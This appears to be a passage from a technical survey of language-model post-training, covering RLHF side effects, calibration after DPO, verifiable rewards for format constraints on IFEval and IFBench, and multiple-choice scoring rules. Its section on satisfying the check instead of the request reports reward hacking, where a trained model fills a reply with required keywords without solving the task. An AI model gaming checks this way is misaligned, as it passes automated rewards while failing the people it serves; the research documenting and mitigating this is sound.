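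To test whether their models obeyed format constraints, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark whether each reply satisfied any explicit constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. The RLHF models met such constraints more often than GPT-3 when results from all three model sizes were pooled.

This comparison does not show that RLHF alone produced the gain, because the RLHF models had also trained on demonstrations, about a quarter of which came with a constraint. Labelers rated models trained only on demonstrations too, and these would make a better baseline, but the team draws its conclusion only from the comparison with GPT-3. The test prompts also came from people using early InstructGPT models, which the team acknowledges probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

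The RLHF models did worse when an instruction contained several constraints, or one that was hard to meet, such as summarizing a text in a set number of sentences. A reward model assigns a single score to the whole reply, so a well-written answer that misses one of three constraints may still get a high one.

Raters' preferences could also make a model's answers less clear. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. On a multiple-choice test, such a reply might never name a letter, even if the model gives the right option the highest probability.

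### Lower scores on standard tests, and a repair

RLHF made InstructGPT more popular with labelers but lowered its scores on several public tests. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of 10,042 items about how a short description continues. The evaluator compares the average log-probability per token of the options, so the model writes nothing. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model reads a passage and writes an answer, and a program compares its words with a reference answer. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, as accuracy in percent for HellaSwag and word-overlap scores out of 100 for the others:

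| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

Much of the loss in benchmark performance appeared before RLHF. On zero-shot DROP, the PPO model scored 14 points below GPT-3, and the supervised-only model was already nearly 12 points below. This split between the two training stages is approximate, because PPO didn't start from the model in the "supervised only" column. That model was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while PPO's starting model was trained for two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

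Some of the loss may come from the form of the answers. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". The reply "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its nine words match the reference. The word-overlap score, F1, combines the share of the reply's words that match with the share of the reference's words that the reply includes, so this reply scores about 50 instead of 100. The evaluation software also cut off every reply at the first line break, so an answer after an introductory line would have scored nothing.

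Solved examples in the prompt show the model how short the answer should be. With these examples, the supervised-only model matched GPT-3 on DROP, which suggests that it could still understand the passages and had mainly answered in the wrong form. The PPO model remained more than 7 points behind GPT-3 even with examples, so wordiness may not fully explain its lower score. Wordiness also cannot explain the lower score on HellaSwag, where the model does not write a reply.

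The team reversed much of the performance loss with the γ term in the objective, which trained the model on ordinary pretraining text during PPO. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as PPO answers. HellaSwag accuracy rose above GPT-3's, and few-shot SQuADv2 performance returned to GPT-3's level, but zero-shot DROP performance hardly recovered. Labelers liked the models trained this way about as much as those trained with PPO alone.

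In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not restore the scores and sharply reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, and those prompts are not much like a reading-comprehension test.

### Confidence in the option letters

Preference training can also change the probabilities of the option letters without changing which letter comes out on top. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right: among answers with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort *N* answers into *G* groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

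$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{|b_g|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b_g) - \text{conf}(b_g)\big|$$

Here |*b*<sub>g</sub>| is the number of answers in group *g*. In multiple-choice work, the confidence is typically the probability of the top letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters. This excludes the probability of other openings, such as "The" or "Sure", so a model could be perfectly calibrated on the letters even if it rarely begins its reply with one.

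The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched its accuracy, but they matched much less closely after post-training. Average accuracy on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% for the RLHF model. OpenAI compared only the base and final models, so its results don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any supervised training before it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) has the same limitation. It attributes differences between Llama 2's base and Chat versions to RLHF, though Meta had also instruction-tuned the Chat version.

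Models published after each training stage allow a better comparison. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three successive models that the Allen Institute for AI had trained from Llama 3.1 8B. On the medical exam questions of MedMCQA, the calibration error was 14.9% after supervised tuning, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The slightly older Llama 3 8B base model had an error of 9.5% on the same test. In this family, supervised tuning probably increased the error somewhat, DPO clearly increased it more, and the last stage made almost no difference.

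In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in another model family and offer an explanation. They asked three versions of Mistral 7B open-ended questions, sampled 50 answers to each question, and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that agreed. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated.

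They attribute this to the training loss. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its chosen answer on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If each question has two possible answers, the model's average next-token loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining and supervised tuning both use this loss, so they push the model towards probabilities that match its accuracy. DPO and reward maximization do not include this correction.

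Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting overconfidence as *preference collapse* in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. A model trained on preferences comes to favor the winning answer more strongly than the raters did, and this bias carries over to multiple-choice options. The reweighting formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives C 70% and A 30%, C is correct 70% of the time, and raters also prefer C in 70% of comparisons. The reward gap is then log(7/3). With β at 0.5, the formula raises C to 93%. The model still chooses C and is still right 70% of the time, so its test score stays the same, but its confidence is now 23 points too high.

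On a mixture of MMLU and two similar tests, Xiao's team measured calibration errors of 15.6% to 20.1% in three open models trained with DPO. These figures probably overstate the typical problem, because the team deliberately chose poorly calibrated models. Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in the team's tests, so preference training doesn't always lead to severe overconfidence.

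The damage is also largely reversible. Further supervised training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions cut the error of one of the three models, a Tülu model based on Llama 3.1 8B, from 19.5% to 2.4% and slightly raised its accuracy. Luo and colleagues instead divided the model's raw option scores by a constant, without retraining it. They chose the constant by comparing the model's confidence with a base model's on questions where both picked the same option. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the average error on MMLU subjects from 16.4% to 8.4%. Accuracy stayed the same because dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change which option ranks first.

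Even successive training stages differ in both data and loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by training Qwen3-4B on identical questions and correct answers with supervised tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Supervised tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and GRPO made calibration worse, which points to the training method as a cause. However, the starting model was already tuned, and the rejected answers in the DPO pairs for classification questions were random wrong options, which are much cruder than human preferences.

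Part of the apparent effect of training comes from the prompt. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence on 22,267 factual questions. These were written answers, so the confidence is an average over their tokens. The team tested each tuned model both with its chat template and with the plain prompt that it used for the base model:

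| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support this only weakly. With the same plain prompt, the tuned models make at least four times as many confident errors as their bases, so training has an effect. However, 529 of Llama's 619 additional errors and 546 of Qwen's 832 appear only when the chat template is on. The exact numbers are also somewhat uncertain, since the paper's main comparison gives 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B instead of 924.

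## Rewards from checkable output constraints

A reward model may overlook a broken format constraint in a well-written reply. For many constraints, a short program can do the checking instead. Suppose the glucose question, in the version where GLUT4 is option C, comes with the instruction "Answer with only a single letter". This Python function tests whether a reply obeys it:

```python
def is_single_letter(reply):
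    return reply.strip() in ["A", "B", "C", "D"]
```

The `strip` command removes spaces and line breaks from both ends of the reply, and the function returns True only if what remains is exactly one of the four letters. "C" passes, but "The correct answer is C" fails because of the extra words, and "C." fails because of the full stop. The wrong option, "A", also passes because the function checks only the form of the answer. Developers use programs like this to test and train models.

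### Strict and loose scores on IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the most popular test of this kind, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts adds one to three constraints to an ordinary request. The constraints come from 25 templates, such as a word limit, an exact number of bullet points, a ban on commas, output in JSON and a choice from a list of options. The team used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked every prompt by hand.

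The strict score applies the check to the reply exactly as the model wrote it, which can be harsh. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type make the comparison fail. The loose score therefore tries eight versions of the reply and accepts it if any of them passes:

$$\text{loose}(y,c) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} \text{check}_c\big(T_t(y)\big)$$

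Here *y* is the reply, *c* is the constraint, and the check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The transformations *T* combine three edits: removing the bold and italic markers, deleting the first line and deleting the last line. Applying or skipping each edit gives eight versions of the reply, including the original. Loose scoring doesn't penalize a model for writing "Sure, here it is:" on a separate line before the letter. It can also miss a real failure, because a reply that is over its word limit may pass once the first line is deleted.

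Evaluators also choose whether to count prompts or individual constraints. A prompt counts as a success only if the reply meets all its constraints, so a model that independently meets each of three constraints 90% of the time passes about 73% of such prompts. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 passed 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. It met 83.6% and 85.4% of individual constraints, respectively. These four scores span 8.5 points even though they come from the same replies, and none of them measures whether the replies did the rest of what the user asked.

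### From a check to a training signal

The *Tulu 3* report (2024) introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The objective is the same as in RLHF, including the KL penalty, but a checking program replaces the reward model. A reply gets a reward of 10 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. The training set had about 15,000 prompts with format constraints and about 15,000 maths problems with known answers. The team took the constraints from IFEval's templates, so IFEval could no longer measure how well the trained model handled unfamiliar constraints.

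Tülu 3's developers used PPO, which needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average of a group of answers instead. For each prompt, the training software goes through four steps:

1. It has the model write a group of *G* answers, for example 16.
2. It runs the check on each answer to get the rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>.
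3. It converts each reward into an *advantage*, which is positive for answers above the group's average and negative for answers below it.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The advantage of answer *i* is its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

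With pass-or-fail rewards and 16 answers, the advantages depend only on how many answers pass:

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 of 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 of 16 | none | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare passing answer and strongly discourages a rare failing one. If all the answers to a prompt pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the prompt contributes no reward signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant that keeps only groups of answers with at least one right and one wrong.

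The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before GRPO can strengthen the behavior. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the version of Tülu 3 trained only with instruction tuning. Its IFEval score was more than 20% higher when a prompt counted as solved if any of 64 attempts passed than when it had a single attempt, so the model could already produce compliant replies to many prompts that it usually failed.

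The full objective limits how far one round of training can move the model:

$$J(\theta) = E\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

In this formula, |*y*<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and ρ<sub>i,t</sub> is the current probability of token *t* in that answer divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The *clip* function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful answer by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective further until the model has written a new group of answers. The term β*D*<sub>KL</sub> is a KL penalty, as in RLHF. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a reply starts with "The" and fails the single-letter check,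 "The" becomes less likely along with everything after it.

Users often set several constraints at once. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, add up the checks for all *n* constraints in a prompt:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is the result of check *i*, *m*<sub>i</sub> is a multiplier and *w*<sub>i</sub> is a weight. If each constraint is worth 1, an answer that meets two out of three earns 2. This partial credit lets GRPO compare the answers in a group even when none meets every constraint. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, although no IFEval prompt has more than three.

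### Unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin's team also built a test called IFBench, with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. The prompts add constraints to real users' chatbot requests that the team had held back from public release. People checked that each request and constraint fit together. Some constraints resemble everyday instructions, such as choosing an answer from a list of options without explaining it. Others are deliberately awkward, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, or writing two statements for every question.

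By then, many models scored 80% or more on IFEval, some with only 2 billion parameters. But leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The final Tülu 3 8B model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 templates. That is plausible for Tülu 3, whose developers trained it on those templates, but the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores can't establish it alone. The team deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench, and a model trained for neither test would probably also have more trouble writing words with a prime number of letters than avoiding commas.

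One of their experiments is better evidence that training transfers imperfectly. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range or a wider one. Transfer also varied between types of constraint. Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out constraints on capital letters or layout made almost no difference.

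### Tülu 3 8B, stage by stage

Pyatkin and colleagues report scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each of its training stages. They also started again from the DPO version and trained it with GRPO on format constraints only, using IFEval's templates and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. The last row of the table shows the result. AlpacaEval is a test of ordinary requests that compares a model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. All scores are percentages:

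| Training so far | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| + DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| + DPO + original RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| + DPO + constraint-only RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

DPO doesn't check constraints, but it raised IFEval by 8.3 points. Some of its preference data did concern constraints, including pairs in which the rejected reply answered a slightly different set of constraints. The original RLVR stage raised IFEval by only 1.3 points, less than the standard error of about 1.7 points for a score near 82% on 541 prompts. Half of the RLVR prompts were maths problems, and the GSM8K score rose by 3.3 points.

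The 11-point IFEval gain from constraint-only training is far too large to be due to chance. The 19-point gain on IFBench matters more, because training did not include those constraints. IFBench scores rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting constraints.

MMLU fell from 68.7% to 66.4% as the model became much better at following format instructions. In the Olmo 3 experiment, by contrast, constraint data had raised MMLU by nearly 12 points. Both evaluations extract the chosen option from a written answer, so a model that often fails to give a clear letter can gain many points from format training. Tülu 3 probably had little left to gain this way after DPO.

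The *Tulu 3* report describes its IFEval scoring as loose and by prompt, but labels the IFEval row of a results table "Strict". The published 82.4% is most likely a loose score, because Peng and colleagues got 82.8% with loose scoring and 79.7% with strict scoring when they tested the finished model.

Pyatkin and colleagues also applied constraint-only RLVR directly to base models. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench, worse than the Tülu 3 version on familiar constraints but better on new ones. The base models used a prompt template with an instruction to reason before answering, while the tuned models kept their own templates. The higher IFBench score may come from the reasoning rather than from starting with a base model.

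### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

The checking programs can also produce training data for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers to their constraint prompts from five models. They then paired an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one, for 31,751 prompts. They trained Tülu 3 8B on these pairs with DPO and on the same prompts with GRPO, and scored the results strictly:

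| Starting model | Method | IFEval, % | IFBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After instruction tuning | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO was clearly better on IFEval, by 9 to 10 points. On IFBench, it led by 3.4 points when trained from one starting model and by 1.3 when trained from the other. Each IFBench score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so these results don't establish an advantage on new constraints.

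The two methods also trained the model on different answers. DPO used a fixed set of answers from other models, which met all the constraints only 6% to 26% of the time. GRPO used the model's own answers and kept checking new ones as the model improved. GRPO's lead on IFEval could come from these new answers as much as from its different loss.

### Satisfying the check instead of the request

The AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5% to 21.3% after constraint-only RLVR. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate replies to the test prompts without showing it the constraints, and it rated the original model's replies higher than the retrained model's. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because obeying an odd constraint can make a reply seem less natural to a reader who doesn't know about it, but the model had also learned to neglect the request itself.

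In their most extreme example, the task is to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, several keywords, the word "interview" at least five times and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeated the required words in bold without attempting the problem. This reply scores well on the checks. When a model gets better at earning the reward but worse at the intended task, researchers call it *reward hacking* or *over-optimization*.

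The *Tulu 3* report had already described a milder version. Some training runs reached 84.8% on IFEval but did worse on other tests, so the team released a different model. Weakening the KL penalty let the model move further from its starting point, which usually lowered its average score.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to repair the damage by adding a general reward model. If a reply earns anything from the checks, its final reward *F* is that amount, *V*, plus an adjustment *b*. The adjustment depends on whether the reward model's score *S* is above 7, which is roughly its average:

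$$F = V + b(S), \qquad b(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } S > 7 \\ -0.5 & \text{for } S \le 7 \end{cases}$$

A reply that earns nothing from the checks gets no adjustment.

Suppose each of the four flower-shop constraints is worth 1 point. With the checks alone, the list of keywords earns 4 points, and a proper solution that falls short of 972 words earns 3. If the reward model scores only the proper solution above 7, the list's reward drops to 3.5 and the solution's rises to 4. A proper solution that misses two constraints would still earn less than the list, 3 points compared with 3.5.

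The combined reward raised AlpacaEval to 31.6%, recovering 10.3 of the 12.2 lost points. The model scored 86.1% on IFEval and 30% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight. That is fair for IFEval, but on IFBench the model kept less than a quarter of the gain from constraint-only training. The combined run also used fewer answers per prompt, so the new reward may not have caused the whole loss.

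Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, attribute the problem to the separation between the constraint and the task. They report that training on Pyatkin's constraints often leads to reward hacking and barely helps on their own test, in which a model drafts a structured document. They instead turn the content of each section into constraints too, so a reply that gets the format right but contains no meaningful document receives almost no reward. However, a language model has to judge the content, and its verdicts matched human ones only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

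### Constraints that no program can check

Peng and colleagues use a program to check constraints on length, format and keywords. They use a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge all other constraints, such as whether a reply is polite or suits a ten-year-old, which a short program can't check. The reward is the average of two scores, one for the program-checked constraints and one for the model-judged constraints. Each score is 1 if the reply meets all the constraints in its group and 0 otherwise.

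They tested this division of labor on pairs of responses in which one followed the instructions better. The program alone picked the better response in 60.6% of pairs that differed on a checkable constraint, but in only 13.2% of pairs that differed on style or content, presumably because ties counted as errors. QwQ-32B alone was right in 31.5% and 48.1%, respectively. It did particularly badly on length and keywords, which require counting. Together, the program and QwQ-32B were right in 58.1% of all pairs, so the reward still contained a lot of noise.

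Training with this reward nevertheless raised the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on strict IFEval. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, and its score on a harder version of MMLU barely changed. The AlpacaEval score fell in Pyatkin's experiment, but Peng's team started from a model that had not gone through DPO and had a very low AlpacaEval score, so the score had much less room to fall. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that the judge prevented reward hacking.

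A large judge is also slow. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, train a small classifier without human labels. They have the model answer an instruction without a certain constraint and then with it, and treat the first answer as a failure and the second as a success. For a series of constraints *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, added one at a time, the classifier *f* minimizes:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\log f(o_k,c_k) + \log\big(1-f(o_{k-1},c_k)\big)\Big]$$

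Here *o*<sub>k</sub> is the answer to the instruction with the first *k* constraints, and *f* is the estimated probability that an answer satisfies the constraint. Some labels will be wrong, since an answer can be polite even when the instruction doesn't ask for politeness. The classifier's rankings matched human rankings less closely than QwQ-32B's did (a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.73), but it took 0.3 seconds per group of answers instead of 35.7.

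This classifier, together with program checks, raised the IFEval score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 61.7% to 71.7%. Without the program checks, the model reached 67.5%. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to ordinary tuned models and reports lower scores on some general tests.

Judging remains the weak point of both approaches. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found significant deficiencies in current models' ability to rank responses by how well they follow instructions. A model in training can exploit a judge's errors just as it can exploit a crude keyword check.

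### Reasoning training and format constraints

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of working before its final answer. Developers often train such models with RLVR on maths problems, where the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested whether this makes models worse at following format constraints. They gave 23 reasoning models 420 maths problems, each with one to three checkable constraints. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.7% of its replies.

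That low score alone doesn't show that reasoning training caused the failures. For a more direct test, Fu and colleagues took base models and trained each one in several ways. Qwen2.5-7B changed the most:

| Training | All constraints met, % | Maths accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Supervised, on long worked solutions | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
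| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a format bonus | 14.5 | 24.8 |

The format bonus, a small reward for putting the reasoning between special markers, recovered most of the lost compliance but reduced the maths gain. Compliance also fell in the three other models in every run without the bonus, but by about 2 points or less, which could be chance in any single run. All four models started with low compliance, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a well-tuned model would lose.

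Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the user's constraint and the final answer. Replies with longer reasoning broke more constraints, although harder problems could explain both the length and the failures. The researchers therefore made a small model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and its compliance fell steadily. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised the share of Qwen3-32B's replies that met all constraints from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its maths accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%.

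The trade-off is not inevitable, however. Ren's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 10 points on IFEval while its average on six general tests stayed at 52.0%, although its scores on two maths competitions fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) reports similar success with instructions about the reasoning itself. Qwen3-32B learned to follow them and kept most of its ability on olympiad-style maths. Training it to imitate GPT-5's complete reasoning instead caused a decline, possibly because GPT-5 reasons differently. The loss of compliance in Fu's experiments therefore seems to depend largely on the rewards and examples used in training, rather than on reasoning itself.

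### Scores of open-weight models in 2026

Scores on both tests have risen a great deal since 2025. LLM Stats, a leaderboard site, listed Qwen3.5-27B as the best open model on IFEval in June 2026. The site's separate page, LLM Stats' *IFBench*, gives the same model 76.5%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, which reports independent runs, showed the open-weight MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% in November 2026, just behind the overall leader, Grok 4.3, at 83.3%. For older and smaller models, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives scores on IFBench and on the English part of a multilingual version of IFEval:

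| Open-weight model | IFEval or English version, % | IFBench, % |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | – | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | – | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 91.9 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77 | 23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62 | 13 |

These scores come from different evaluators, so small differences between them mean little. IFEval still separates weak models from strong ones, but the strongest models score close to its maximum. IFBench scores vary much more, though two Qwen3.5 models of very different sizes score the same. With only 300 prompts, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so IFBench can't reliably rank the top models either. Its constraints have also been public since 2025, so the higher scores may partly reflect training on similar ones.

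Newer tests leave models more room to improve. *ComplexIF* (2026) combines constraints with multi-turn conversations. Goldstein and colleagues tested four recent open-weight models on documents in which every constraint applies to the whole reply, as in IFEval. Kimi K3 averaged 0.84 out of 1, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.81, Qwen3.8 0.73 and GLM-5.3 0.60 (each ±0.03). When the constraints applied to separate sections, all four scored between 0.86 and 0.95, and GLM-5.3 matched Qwen3.8.

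## Four ways to score a multiple-choice question

A model can get a multiple-choice question right or wrong depending on how the evaluator obtains its answer. Evaluators use four main rules:

- *Letter scoring*, the original MMLU method, lists the options in the prompt and takes the most probable option letter as the answer, even if another token is more likely.
- *Full-answer scoring* also lists the options, but compares the probabilities of whole lines, each made up of a letter and its option's text.
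- *Cloze scoring* leaves the list out and compares the probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question.
- *Written-answer scoring* lists the options, lets the model write a reply and extracts its choice from the text.

### One question under each rule

Suppose a test includes the question "Which part of the body makes insulin?" with the options A. Liver, B. Kidneys, C. The beta cells of the pancreas, and D. Muscle tissue. The right answer is C. The question and all the probabilities below are invented.

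With the options listed and "Answer:" at the end of the prompt, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.40. "C" gets 0.12, "A" 0.07, "B" 0.03 and "D" 0.02. Letter scoring compares only the four letters, so it picks C and marks the model correct, although the letters together have a probability of only 0.24.

Under written-answer scoring, if the software always takes the most probable token, the reply starts with "The" and might read "The pancreas makes insulin." A program that looks for an option letter finds none and gives no point, while one that matches the reply to the options' text would probably pick C.

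Full-answer scoring adds the log-probability of the rest of the line to that of the letter. The model has the options in its prompt, so after "C" it mostly copies, but each copied token still costs a little:

| Option | Letter | Rest of the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Liver | −2.66 | −0.20 | −2.86 |
| B. Kidneys | −3.51 | −0.20 | −3.71 |
| C. The beta cells of the pancreas | −2.12 | −0.90 | −3.02 |
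| D. Muscle tissue | −3.91 | −0.30 | −4.21 |

Option A now wins, because C has the longest line to copy. In cloze scoring the model has no list to copy from, so length has a larger effect. If each word is one token, the scores might be:

| Option text | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 1 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Kidneys | 1 | −3.90 | −3.90 |
| The beta cells of the pancreas | 6 | −5.40 | −0.90 |
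| Muscle tissue | 2 | −4.80 | −2.40 |

"Liver" has the highest sum, and the beta cells option has the highest average. But the average is also biased. After "The beta", the words "cells", "of" and "the" are easy to predict, which raises the average. A wrong option with a predictable ending could score highest for the same reason.

### Length normalization

Adjusting cloze scores for the length of the options is called *length normalization*. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, list the versions in common use. For an option *a* and a question *q*, the score is one of these:

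$$\begin{aligned}
\text{none:}\quad & \ln P(a\mid q)\\
\text{per token:}\quad & \ln P(a\mid q)\,/\,\text{number of tokens in } a\\
\text{per character:}\quad & \ln P(a\mid q)\,/\,\text{number of characters in } a\\
\text{PMI:}\quad & \ln\big(P(a\mid q)\,/\,P(a\mid u)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In the last formula, *u* is a prompt that contains only "Answer:". PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much the question raises the probability of the option. This helps with options that are correct but unusually worded. "Whirlpool bath" is a rarer phrase than "Bathtub" in any context, and dividing by *P*(*a* | *u*) corrects for this difference.

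The choice of scoring method can change a score a lot. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) tested GPT-3 on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions. Cloze scoring gave 35.0% with no normalization, 46.8% per token and 57.4% with PMI. On a yes-or-no test, Gu and colleagues found that dividing by the number of characters slightly helped some models, because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

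Cloze scoring has other drawbacks that no normalization removes. The model can't compare the options with one another, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the rest of the list. With four options, cloze scoring also takes four passes through the model, or eight with PMI, while letter scoring takes one.

### The 2023 leaderboard discrepancy

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face traced the gap to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the original MMLU code, which uses letter scoring, while the leaderboard used a harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which at the time used full-answer scoring. Stanford's HELM harness used a third method, in which the model generated an answer and the harness checked whether it was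 the right letter.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three, with five solved examples in each prompt. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Generated letter (HELM) | Full answer (EleutherAI) | Letter probability (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
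| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

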